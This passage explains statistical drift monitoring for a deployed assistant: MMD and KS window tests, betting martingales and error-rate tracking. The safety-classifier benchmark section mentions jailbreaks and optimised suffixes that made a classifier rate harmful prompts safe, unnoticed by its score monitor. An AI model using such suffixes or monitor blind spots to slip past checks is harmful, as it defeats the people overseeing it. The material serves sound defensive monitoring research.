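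For some kernels, including the one above, the true MMD is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. Even then, an estimate from finite samples will differ from 0, so the operator needs a threshold. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes the permutation test, which pools the two samples, splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. After 1,000 such splits, the operator raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. Exchangeability justifies the shuffling and keeps the false-alarm rate of a single comparison at 5%.

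MMD can also detect changes that tests on separate measurements miss. Suppose half of the questions are medical and half are long. During calibration the medical questions were the short ones, and now they are the long ones. Separate tests on topic and length would not detect this change, because both shares are still one half.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, compared such tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, into which they injected artificial drift. A fast approximation of MMD detected 80.4% of the changes when drift was strong, with 3.2% false alarms, but it was unreliable when the drift altered the target value in fewer than 0.6% of rows. A KS test on each column raised an alarm every time, with or without drift, because columns that behave like identifiers pushed the statistic to its maximum. An operator who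 tests logged fields one by one should therefore leave out identifiers such as customer numbers.

The nearest thing to a test of the hospital case comes from security research. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, wanted to catch people who send a language model large numbers of queries in order to copy it. They mixed such queries into normal traffic, in windows of 1,500, and computed MMD on the embeddings:

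| Foreign queries in the window | Windows that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| none | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

So 75 foreign queries among 1,500 were enough for detection in more than half of the windows. The detector could probably do somewhat better, because Liu and colleagues aimed for 5% false alarms and got 0.3%. They set the threshold from single comparisons between two normal samples, but averaged each incoming window's result over 20 reference samples, which reduces its variation. But many of the foreign queries came from templates or from a different field than the normal ones. Detection was harder when they resembled the normal traffic, as a hospital's general questions might.

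Comparing questions with MMD can't detect a change in their right answers either. The embedding model may also ignore the property that matters, such as whether a question rests on a false premise.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared KS tests with MMD on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, after applying shifts that ranged from faint noise to the removal of a whole class. They were surprised to find that separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. The KS tests worked best on the image classifier's own class probabilities, which gives some support for monitoring a model's own scores.

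They also found that shifts are hard to detect when they affect only a small share of the images. With 100 new images, the best KS setup detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten, averaged over the types of shift. With 10,000 images, it detected 86% and 66%. Their tests also raised an alarm about the official training and test sets of the digit collection, which are supposed to be a random split. The difference is real, because the sixes slant differently in the two sets, but it does not harm the classifier.

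### Choosing the window and the threshold

A short window reacts quickly, but only to large changes. A burst of 30 odd questions makes up 30% of a window of 100 but only 2% of a window of 1,500, which is too little to detect. Detecting a steady 5% of questions from the hospital requires the long window, which takes more than a day to fill at 1,000 questions a day. An operator who wants to detect both kinds of change can run two windows and divide the permitted false alarms between them.

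The textbook threshold is designed for a single comparison, but a monitor makes many. At 1,000 questions a day, testing ten separate windows of 100 would produce a false alarm every other day on average. Using a window that moves forward with each question creates even more chances for a false alarm.

It is safer to get the threshold from simulated operation:

1. Assemble many streams of questions from a period without shift, each as long as the period the threshold should cover.
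2. Run the monitor on each stream, with the same window and reference size as in use, and record the highest value of D.
3. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima, so that about one unshifted stream in 20 raises an alarm.

This accounts for overlapping windows and the many tied scores that semantic entropy produces. It doesn't cover streams longer than the simulated ones, so a monitor that runs indefinitely needs the methods in the next section.

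Drift detectors are comparable only after each has been tuned to raise no false alarms on streams without shift. *What Changed?* (2026) attempted this tuning on several well-known detectors. DDM and EDDM had no such setting within the range tested. Page-Hinkley needed a threshold so high that it missed every change in one of the benchmark streams.

### A benchmark with four safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind of monitor on language-model inputs. The test covered four guard models, which give each prompt a probability of being unsafe. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small text classifiers with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion.

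Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from one of five shifted collections:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- prompts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- real jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules) from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix that an automated search had optimised to fool a classifier

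A KS monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference, the first 100 or 200 scores in the stream. There were 20 random seeds for each combination of classifier, shift and window, for a total of 800 runs. A run counted as a success if the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised no alarm on a separate control stream without shift.

By this measure, 694 of the 800 runs succeeded, or 86.8%. The monitor missed no shifts, and all 106 failures were due to false alarms. An alarm came before the shift in 68 runs and on the control stream in 45, with 7 runs counted in both groups. The mean detection delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

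| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes | False alarms on control streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

The middle columns give the mean delay, in prompts, over the successful runs for both windows together. Paraphrases took more than twice as long to detect with the two large models as with DeBERTa, while optimised suffixes were DeBERTa's slowest case and among the fastest for the large models. An operator who replaces the model behind a monitor therefore can't assume that the old delays still apply. The differences in false alarms are harder to interpret. Leong set each threshold at the 97th percentile of the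 maxima from only 50 streams, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest maxima and could easily have been different. One of those 50 streams also contained the same prompts as the control stream, so the false-alarm rates are not an independent check.

In these shifts, every prompt after the 500th came from the new collection, so a delay of 40 means that about 40 of the 100 prompts in the window were new. In a separate simulation with DeBERTa, where only a fraction of the prompts changed, a window of 100 detected four in five shifts only when at least 20% of the prompts were new, and detection took 365 prompts on average. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, detected 4% new traffic after about 930 prompts. That would suit the hospital case, but CUSUM's false alarm rate was nearly 100% in one run on mixed harmless traffic and under 7% in another, and Leong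 does not claim that the method is robust.

The benchmark shows that the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were all harmless, so a classifier that correctly recognises harmful prompts will change its scores and set off the alarm. Leong also streamed 22 suffix attacks that had made DeBERTa rate a harmful prompt as safe. The classifier was failing on these attacks, yet the monitor on its scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs, so Leong also tests a comparison with a second classifier. Some of the collections also had faults. The software cut every text after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long examples, and a sizeable minority of the paraphrases were refusals by GPT-4o.

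Leong has corrected the paper repeatedly, and the current version lists nineteen changes to the previous one. One change fixed a fault in how the code handled tied scores, which had inflated D. Any monitor of semantic entropy is worth checking for the same fault. When Leong repeated all 800 runs with the corrected code, the number of successes rose from 693 to 694, so the main result is stable.

Leong also corrected an earlier version's finding that another test detected weak shifts better than KS. That test had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. With 500 scores, the KS threshold fell from 0.292 to 0.187, and KS detected the shift in all 10 streams where new traffic rose gradually to 30%, up from 4.

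### False alarms under mixed traffic

The harmless prompts in the benchmark all came from one dataset. Real users also ask for code, write stories and hold long conversations, and a classifier scores each kind of harmless prompt a little differently. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five such sources and ran the DeBERTa monitor on them with its old threshold. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

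The KS test worked as designed, because it reacts to any difference between two distributions and the mixture did differ from the single dataset. Creative writing contributed most. DeBERTa rated 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed these before the test, but the scores of the remaining prompts still differed from the reference. The rate might have been even higher with the removed prompts included, as they would be in real traffic.

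The false-alarm rate fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture. To do the same, the assistant's operator needs questions from the actual deployment, covering weekdays, weekends and every group of users in realistic proportions. The calibration streams should keep whole conversations together, because questions from one conversation resemble each other and make windows vary more than independent questions would. The operator also needs to hold out part of the sample to check the resulting false-alarm rate. A higher threshold makes the monitor less sensitive, and Leong does not report how much sensitivity the recalibrated monitor lost.

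Such a sample can be hard to obtain. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes services where privacy rules forbid developers to look at any user's question, and proposes recording only harmless attributes instead. Software inside the protected environment logs each question's length, and a language model there assigns the question to categories such as topic. The developers then compare the distributions of these attributes, which lets them detect a new topic but not a change that the categories leave out.

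Recalibrating the monitor does not change the gate's threshold. If the "representative" sample already includes the hospital's questions, the recalibrated monitor will treat them as normal, but the threshold will still be based on calibration data that excludes them. The operator should therefore label some of the sample and confirm that the error rate among accepted answers is within the promised limit before using the rest to recalibrate the monitor.

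A more selective remedy is to state which changes are acceptable. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) observes that people often respond to unwanted alarms by making the detector less sensitive to all changes. Its method lets the operator specify a context, such as the time of day, and raises an alarm only for differences that a change of context does not explain. In its example, a wildlife camera that records only wolves and owls at night raises no alarm, but an owl in a daytime batch does. The assistant's operator could use the mix of topics as the context, but only if the guarantee holds for each topic separately. If the guarantee holds only on average, a doubling of the drug-dose questions can be enough to invalidate it, and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

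## Monitoring without a growing number of false alarms

Repeated window tests produce more and more false alarms even if the questions never change. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k tests is

1 − 0.95^k

If a monitor runs ten independent tests a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after one day and 97% after a week. Using simulation to set a threshold that limits the chance to 5% over a whole month slows this growth, but the chance still reaches 46% over a year.

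The operator could instead divide a single 5% false-alarm budget among all the tests, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The tenth test would then have a false-alarm rate of 0.005% and could detect only very large shifts. It would also ignore the evidence from the first nine windows. Testing by betting uses one 5% budget for the monitor's whole life and carries the evidence from each question over to the next.

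### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the questions have changed. The gambler chooses a bet before each question arrives. The question's uncertainty score then multiplies the wealth by a factor b, which is never negative:

new wealth = old wealth × b(score)

The bet is fair if b averages at most 1 as long as there is no shift.

Suppose half of the unshifted questions score above a certain cutoff. The gambler stakes 20% of the current wealth on the next score being above it, which multiplies the wealth by 1.2 if it is and by 0.8 if it isn't. These factors average to 1, so without a shift the gambler can't expect to gain. If the share of scores above the cutoff rises to 70%, the wealth typically grows by 6% per question and passes 20 after about 50 questions.

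Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often a fair gambler gets rich by luck:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, which happens with probability q. The gambler's average final wealth is then at least 20q. In a fair game, no stopping rule can raise that average above the starting wealth of 1, so q is at most 1/20.

An operator who raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, and can check the wealth after every question without correcting for repeated checks. Statisticians call such a wealth process a test martingale. Wealth can be low even when something has changed, since the gambler may have bet in the wrong direction or started too early.

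### Betting on ranks

The bet above requires knowing the true share of unshifted scores above the cutoff, but a calibration sample only gives an estimate. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by betting on ranks. Each new score gets a rank r between 0 and 1, roughly the share of all scores so far that lie below it. Under exchangeability, every rank is equally likely, as with conformal p-values, and earlier ranks don't help predict the next one. Any bet that averages at most 1 over evenly spread ranks is therefore fair. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the false-alarm limit then holds for as long as the monitor runs, provided no two scores are equal.

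A common choice is

b = 1 + η × (r − 1/2)

where η sets the size and direction of the bet. With η = 1, a rank of 0.8 multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a rank of 0.2 by 0.7. The software learns η from earlier ranks, so it starts to bet on high ranks after a run of them.

MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* documents two library implementations of this test, so operators don't have to write their own. One bets on an excess of small p-values. The other estimates the whole distribution of p-values as they arrive, so it can respond to more kinds of change but needs a warm-up period. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to martingales that adapt to mild shifts and diagnose the cause of serious ones.

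These methods add every new score to the pool used to rank later ones, so after a shift the pool fills with shifted scores and new ones begin to look normal. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 100 reference scores and 300 unshifted inputs, followed by 2,000 inputs whose scores are one standard deviation higher. The first shifted scores have an average rank of about 0.76. By the end, five-sixths of the pool is shifted, and the expected rank of a new shifted score has fallen to 0.54.

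If a conformal test martingale doesn't grow large enough in time, it may never raise an alarm. There is no general proof that it will eventually detect a shift. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%, and only a small fraction of the martingales detected it.

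### A fixed reference and a penalty

Window tests avoid contamination by keeping their reference fixed, but a martingale that does only this loses its guarantee because every reference sample is slightly unrepresentative. With 1,000 reference scores, unshifted questions might easily have an average rank of 0.51 instead of 0.50. Betting on this difference can increase the martingale's wealth indefinitely, and the best constant bet would turn a wealth of 1 into 20 after about 5,000 unshifted questions. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, a martingale with only a fixed reference exceeded its 5% false-alarm limit even when the reference set was large.

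Leong found the same effect in a betting test of a safety classifier's average score. Over streams of 500 prompts without shift, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when the test used the true average. It rose to as much as 4.5% when the test used an average estimated from 500 scores, and 2.2% with 2,000 scores.

Shaer and colleagues solve the problem by charging the gambler for the uncertainty in the reference:

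b = 1 + κ × (η × (r − 1/2) − |η| × ε)

Here r is the new score's rank in the fixed reference, and η lies between −1 and 1. The penalty width ε comes from a standard inequality for samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the n reference scores below any cutoff is within ε of the true share, where

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The factor κ = 1/(1/2 + ε) only scales the bet so that b stays between 0 and 2.

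If the reference is accurate to within ε, the average rank of unshifted inputs differs from 1/2 by at most ε. On average, the gambler can gain at most |η| × ε from that error, and the penalty subtracts the same amount, so the bet is fair again and Ville's inequality applies.

For 1,000 reference scores and δ = 5%, ε is about 0.043 and κ about 1.84. Suppose the gambler bets η = 0.5 and a shift gives every new question a rank of 0.8. Each question then multiplies the wealth by

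1 + 1.84 × (0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.043) ≈ 1.24

and the wealth passes 20 after 15 questions.

The total chance of a false alarm is higher than 5%, because the reference may be worse than the band allows. It is at most α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75% in this example. An operator who wants 5% overall could set δ to 1% and α to 4%, which raises the penalty width to 0.051 and the alarm threshold to 25.

### What the penalty costs

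The penalty also applies during quiet periods. If the gambler keeps the bet at 0.5 and every quiet question has a rank of exactly 0.5, each question multiplies the wealth by 0.96. After 100 of them the wealth is about 0.02, and the gambler has to win back the loss before the alarm can sound, which adds 19 questions to the delay.

Real ranks spread over the whole range, which makes the loss worse. With the same bet, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.33 and a rank of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.59. Together they leave 79% of the wealth, whereas two ranks of 0.5 leave 92%.

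| Quiet questions before the shift | Typical wealth when the shift begins | Shifted questions until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15 |
| 100, all with rank 0.5 | 0.02 | 34 |
| 100, with ranks spread evenly | 0.0003 | 53 |

Shaer and colleagues let the software learn how much to bet, and set the bet to zero whenever it would be smaller than 0.1, so the software rarely bets during quiet periods.

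The penalty also determines which shifts the monitor can detect. The average rank has to move away from 1/2 by more than ε. Shaer and colleagues prove that the alarm will then eventually come, after a time roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is how far the movement exceeds ε. They tested the method on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, using the entropy of an image classifier's predictions as the score. It detected the corruption faster than the growing-pool version when there were 500 or more reference images, but not when there were 100.

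For the assistant, this matters most when the shift affects only part of the traffic. Suppose the hospital again contributes 5% of the questions, and all of these score higher than the familiar ones. The average rank then rises from 0.50 to 0.525. The penalty is smaller than this rise only with more than 2,950 reference scores, so with 1,000 no constant bet can be expected to grow. With 20,000 reference scores, which need no labels, the penalty is 0.0096, but the best constant bet would still take about 2,300 questions to reach the threshold, or more than two days at 1,000 questions a day.

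A bet on the average rank also misses changes that don't change the average. If half of the new questions get unusually low scores and the other half get unusually high ones, the average rank may stay at 0.5, but a KS test could detect the change.

### Ties and conversations

To use this formula with semantic entropy, an operator needs to break ties between scores at random. Shaer and colleagues define the rank as the share of reference scores at or below the new one. If 60% of the calibration questions have an entropy of 0, each such question gets a rank of 0.60, and the others average about 0.80. The overall average is then 0.68 even without a shift, and a constant bet of 0.5 would typically cause a false alarm within 30 questions. Random tie-breaking instead gives each question with an entropy of 0 a random rank between 0 and 0.60. Shaer and colleagues state their theorem for any distribution,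 but the proof requires unshifted scores to have an average rank of 1/2 in the true distribution, which is false when there are ties. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explicitly assume that the scores have a continuous distribution.

Conversations are harder to handle because Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before it. In this example, the expected rank of the next question must stay between 0.457 and 0.543. If a user has just asked five obscure questions about one topic, the sixth will probably also score high, and a gambler who follows recent ranks can profit without any lasting change in the traffic. Leong suggests sampling at the boundaries between sessions, and notes that this reduces the dependence but doesn't prove that the sample is exchangeable. For the assistant, that could mean monitoring one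 question from each conversation.

### Starting a new gambler at every question

Shifts rarely begin on the first day. A gambler who keeps a constant bet loses wealth until the shift begins, so the detection delay grows in proportion to the length of this quiet period. Setting small bets to zero prevents most of this loss, but the learning rule in Shaer and colleagues' method also takes smaller steps as it collects more data. By a rough calculation, after 4,000 quiet inputs a shift of one standard deviation changes the bet by only about 0.0014 per input. The bet then needs about 70 inputs to reach 0.1, the threshold at which the gambler starts betting.

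Liu and colleagues remove both problems by dividing the initial wealth among an endless series of gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each holds its share in cash until its turn comes, so the one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing and has no old data to unlearn. The shares are

π(s) = ln 2 × ( 1/ln(s+1) − 1/ln(s+2) )

for the gambler that starts at question s. They add up to 1, so the total wealth is still that of a single fair game, and the 5% limit covers all the gamblers together.

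A gambler who starts late has a small share. The one that starts after 1,000 quiet questions has only 0.0000145 and must multiply it by 1.4 million to reach 20 alone. But wealth grows exponentially after a shift, so this takes less time than it might seem. The next table uses the earlier example, with a bet of 0.5 and a rank of 0.8 for every shifted question:

| Quiet questions before the shift | Delay if one gambler bets throughout | Delay for the gambler who starts at the shift |
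|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 53 | 53 |
| 1,000 | about 400 | 67 |
| 10,000 | about 3,900 | 81 |
| 100,000 | about 38,000 | 94 |

Each tenfold increase in the wait multiplies the first delay by about ten but adds only about 14 questions to the second delay. The share shrinks slightly faster than 1/s, so the required growth is slightly more than proportional to s. Because the growth is exponential, the time it takes depends on the logarithm of the required growth.

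The best bet isn't known in advance, so each gambler spreads its share over all possible constant bets, and the successful bets soon hold most of the money. This method, called a universal portfolio, comes from investment theory. After m questions, the gambler's wealth is at least 1/(2m + 1) of what the best constant bet would have earned. The method has no learning rate or cutoff for small bets to tune, so the operator chooses only α and δ.

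### Why some growth in delay is unavoidable

Liu and colleagues also prove that no method with a lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid the logarithmic growth, even if it knows the distributions before and after the shift. They divide questions t to 2t into short windows of d questions. The first alarm can fall in only one window, so without a shift, the chances of it falling in each window add up to at most α. At least one window therefore has a chance of at most α divided by the number of windows.

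Suppose a shift begins at the start of that window. To detect it within d questions, the monitor must be likely to raise an alarm where one would be extremely unlikely without the shift. The evidence must come from those d questions, each of which supplies only a limited amount on average. As t grows, there are more windows, so the permitted chance of a false alarm in one of them shrinks and d must increase with the logarithm of t.

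Classical methods such as CUSUM avoid this limit because their guarantee is weaker: they control the average time until a false alarm, and a false alarm will come eventually. An operator who can tolerate one a year may prefer such a method, since its detection delay need not grow with the monitor's age. A lifetime limit on false alarms makes more sense if an alarm shuts the assistant down or triggers expensive relabelling.

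### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the two earlier ones on artificial scores. They used 1,000 reference scores and 100 runs for each setting, with a sudden shift of one standard deviation. The table gives the median detection delay:

| Quiet inputs before the shift | New gambler at every input | Fixed reference, one learned bet | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|
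| 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |

The advantage was smaller when the shift came gradually. For the slowest drift after 4,000 quiet inputs, the restarting method had a median delay of 88 inputs, compared with 179 for the fixed reference with one learned bet.

In another test, on the corrupted photographs with 1,000 reference images, the corruption began after 8,000 clean images. The restarting method took a median of 51 images to detect it, against 245 for the version with one learned bet. The older methods did better only when the corruption began after just 125 clean images, because they placed no bets during a warm-up period and so didn't lose wealth early on.

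In 1,100 quiet streams of 4,500 artificial scores, with references of 10 to 5,000 scores, the restarting method raised two false alarms and the single learned bet raised three. The 5% limit would have allowed 55, so the penalty is cautious and probably slows detection somewhat. The growing-pool method exceeded its limit in one setting, with a 10% false alarm rate on photographs.

The main practical obstacle is computing. The software has to keep track of every gambler, and on a machine with 32 GB of memory the fast version can handle about 20,000 inputs in one run, or 20 days of the assistant's traffic. A slower version needs about a tenth of the memory, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of inputs. If the operator starts a new monitor every 20 days with a new 5% limit, false alarms will accumulate again, so the limits for successive monitors have to shrink. Monitoring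 only a sample of the questions makes each run last longer but delays detection.

### A martingale for safety classifiers

None of these experiments used language models. Leong tried a martingale on the four safety classifiers from the window-test benchmark. It compares each score with 500 fixed reference scores and computes a two-sided p-value, which is small if the score is unusually high or unusually low. The bet is

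b = 0.3 × p^(−0.7)

Only scores among the most extreme 18% increase the wealth. A score more extreme than every reference score multiplies it by 14, while a typical unshifted score reduces it by about 40%.

This monitor also starts a new gambler with every prompt, but each one starts with a full unit of wealth and bets for 50 prompts. Leong raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 1,000 to allow for 50 gamblers betting at once. Three prompts in a row with scores beyond every reference score are enough to reach it.

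The martingale used the same settings for all four classifiers, and its false-alarm rate was between 0% and 1% on 200 streams without shift for each. The KS monitor's rate was 2.0% to 9.5% on its control streams, even though Leong had tuned its threshold separately for each classifier.

Leong reports 100% detection for the two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, but only 57% to 77% for the two large ones. These figures match a test in which new prompts gradually rose to 30% of traffic, where the martingale detected 57% of shifts for Llama Guard and 77% for ShieldGemma, while the KS monitor detected all of them. At 20% new traffic, the gap was wider, with the martingale detecting 13% and 30% of shifts and the KS monitor 97% and 100%.

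A likely explanation is that the large models already give harmless prompts a wide range of scores, so harmful prompts stand out less and the bet grows more slowly. Suppose 30% of prompts are new. If their scores lie beyond every reference score, a gambler's wealth typically passes 1,000 within about 16 prompts. If their scores only reach a p-value of 0.02, it typically reaches about 220 by the end of the gambler's 50-prompt turn.

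The low false-alarm rate also may not hold in practice. The threshold of 1,000 covers 50 gamblers, but a stream of 500 prompts involves about 500, and the number grows without limit if the monitor runs permanently. Leong also applies no penalty for errors in the reference, and the results could not reveal these errors because Leong drew the quiet test streams from the same 500 scores that served as the reference. Leong therefore presents the rates as measurements and claims no proved long-run bound. One remedy Leong mentions is to give each gambler its own share of a fixed error budget, as Liu and colleagues do.

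Betting was also no faster than a well-calibrated window test. Leong gave the KS monitor and the test that bets on the average score the same 500 reference scores. Over 120 streams, the mean delay was 27.5 prompts for KS and 35.7 for betting. The assistant's operator can therefore use a KS monitor for a month-long trial, with a threshold simulated for that month. For permanent use, the restarting method offers a proved limit on false alarms, but the operator should first measure its delay on the assistant's own scores.

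## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

The monitors described so far raise an alarm when recent questions or their scores differ from the calibration data, whether or not the error rate has changed. In the earlier example, 10% of the accepted answers concern drug doses and are wrong 40% of the time, while the others are wrong 5% of the time. Doubling the share of dose questions raises the error rate from 8.5% to 12%, above the guaranteed limit of 10%, but removing them lowers it to 5%. Both changes shift 10% of the questions between topics, so a monitor that tracks topics reacts about equally to each.

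The error rate can also rise when the questions stay the same. If a regulator halves the recommended dose of several common drugs, people will ask the same questions and the model will give its old answers with the same low entropy. If 70% of the dose answers are now wrong, the overall error rate is 11.5%, but the increase can't be detected from the questions or scores.

### What conformal martingales miss

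In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether conformal test martingales respond to harm. They simulated two overlapping classes of points and a classifier tuned for data with 25% of the points in one class. Raising that share to 75% doubles the error rate, from about 13% to 26%. The martingales used the true labels through their score, which measured how much probability the classifier gave to wrong labels that it ranked above the true one.

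When the share was 75% from the first point, the martingales did not grow because they ranked each score only against other deployment scores. These scores all came from the same shifted source, so they were exchangeable. Starting with 100 unshifted points helped, but most runs still missed the shift.

Slow drift caused a different problem, because the martingales behaved similarly whether or not the drift did much harm. In one simulation the share rose from 10% to 45%, which hardly harmed the classifier, and in another it rose from 50% to 85%, which harmed it badly. A fixed reference sample from the calibration period would solve the problem at the start, but it would still measure how much the scores have changed, not how many more answers are wrong.

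### Tracking the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose to monitor the error rate directly, using labels for at least some of the live cases. Their monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound on the error rate in use > upper bound on the calibration error rate + tolerance

The upper bound comes from a labelled sample collected before launch. The lower bound is updated with each new label and must hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it as often as they like. A false alarm can happen only if at least one bound is wrong, so if each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The proof assumes that cases are independent but makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and labels can arrive late or in batches.

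The tolerance determines which shifts count as harmless. In a test on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas set it at 10 points and applied several distortions to the images. Only moving the digit sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In another test, they added fog to photographs and monitored the coverage of prediction sets with a tolerance of 5 points. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently set off the alarm.

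The assistant's operator has promised a fixed limit, so the monitor can compare the lower bound directly with 10% and needs no estimate of the old error rate. When labels are few, the tightest lower bounds in the paper generally come from betting, and a simple bet shows how many labels an alarm takes. Suppose that each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.5 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.83. The bet is fair at an error rate of 10% and loses money on average at lower rates, so a wealth of 20 is evidence, at the 5% level, that the error rate exceeds 10%. This bet works best if the true error rate is 25%. With the best bet for each error rate, and a shift that is already present when monitoring begins, the typical delays are:

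| True error rate | Labels until the alarm | Days at 50 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | about 1,425 | 29 |
| 15% | about 245 | 5 |
| 25% | about 33 | less than 1 |

Labelling a random 5% of the 1,000 daily answers is enough to catch a severe failure within a day, while a small excess in the error rate takes a month to detect. The sample has to be random, because if the operator labels only the answers that users complain about, the error rate in the sample is a poor estimate of the rate among the rest.

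The version of the test that allows for gradual drift can also be slow to detect a sudden jump, because it tracks the average error rate since launch. Suppose the error rate has been 8% for 100 days, or 5,000 labels, and then jumps to 25%. The average since launch does not pass 10% for another 667 labels, or 13 days, and the alarm comes later still. The operator can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every label, but the guarantee then covers only the average time until a false alarm, as with CUSUM. That average is at least 1/δ labels if each test has a false-alarm rate of δ. To guarantee an average of at least 20,000 labels, the operator must set δ to at most 0.005%, which slows detection.

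### Monitoring without any labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error. Averaging these predictions works badly because the second model is usually inaccurate. In the paper's experiments with tabular data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. The method therefore uses the second model only to flag cases that probably have a high error, with a cutoff chosen on labelled calibration data so that at most 20% of the flagged cases are false discoveries.

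Suppose the second model flags 10% of the assistant's calibration answers, and four in five of those are wrong. Flagged answers that are right then make up 2% of all answers. After launch, the share of flagged answers rises to 20%. If the flagged-but-right share is still at most 2%, as the method assumes, at least 18% of all answers are now wrong. The full test adds statistical margins for both samples, and its false-alarm limit holds if the assumption is true.

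The assumption fails if new questions look difficult but the assistant answers them correctly. If all the additional flagged answers are right, only 8% of answers are flagged and wrong, and the alarm may be false. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of the cases in their own data, but the violations were small, often less than one percentage point.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Each method was scored against the shifts it detected when given the true errors, so the two were not scored against the same set. The shifts also came from groups of cases that the researchers had mostly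 removed from the first model's training data, but apparently not from the second's. The second model could therefore learn in advance where the first would fail.

A more realistic test used US census data. A model trained to predict incomes in each state in 2014 was applied to other states and to later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Because it missed about half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm was little evidence that none had occurred.

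For the assistant, the absence of a warning would be even weaker evidence that a shift is harmless. The second model uses only the input, so the regulator's new doses would not change its predictions. It would also have been trained without any hospital questions if the calibration set contained none.

### What a few labels correct

A judge model can score every answer, but its scores may be biased. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of human labels to measure the bias and subtract it.

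Suppose the judge marks 1,000 of the assistant's answers and finds 6% of them wrong. People label another 100 answers, chosen at random, and find 12 wrong. The judge marks the same 100 answers and finds only 7 wrong, so on this sample its error rate is 5 points too low. The corrected estimate is

6% + (12% − 7%) = 11%

Without the human labels, the operator would have believed the assistant was well within its limit. The labels alone would have given a less precise estimate of 12%. If the judge caught six of the 12 wrong answers and wrongly flagged one right answer, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points for the labels alone and 2.7 for the combination.

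The gain depends on how well the judge agrees with people, so the full formula includes a factor η that sets how much to rely on it:

estimate = η × judge's rate on the unlabelled answers + (true rate − η × judge's rate) on the labelled answers

The estimate uses only the human labels when η = 0 and matches the calculation above when η = 1. In the example, the best η is about 0.72. The estimate is right on average for any η, provided that the labelled answers are a random sample and the software sets η from earlier data only. The monitor then compares a lower bound on this estimate with the limit, as before. If the judge is poor, the alarm may come later, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

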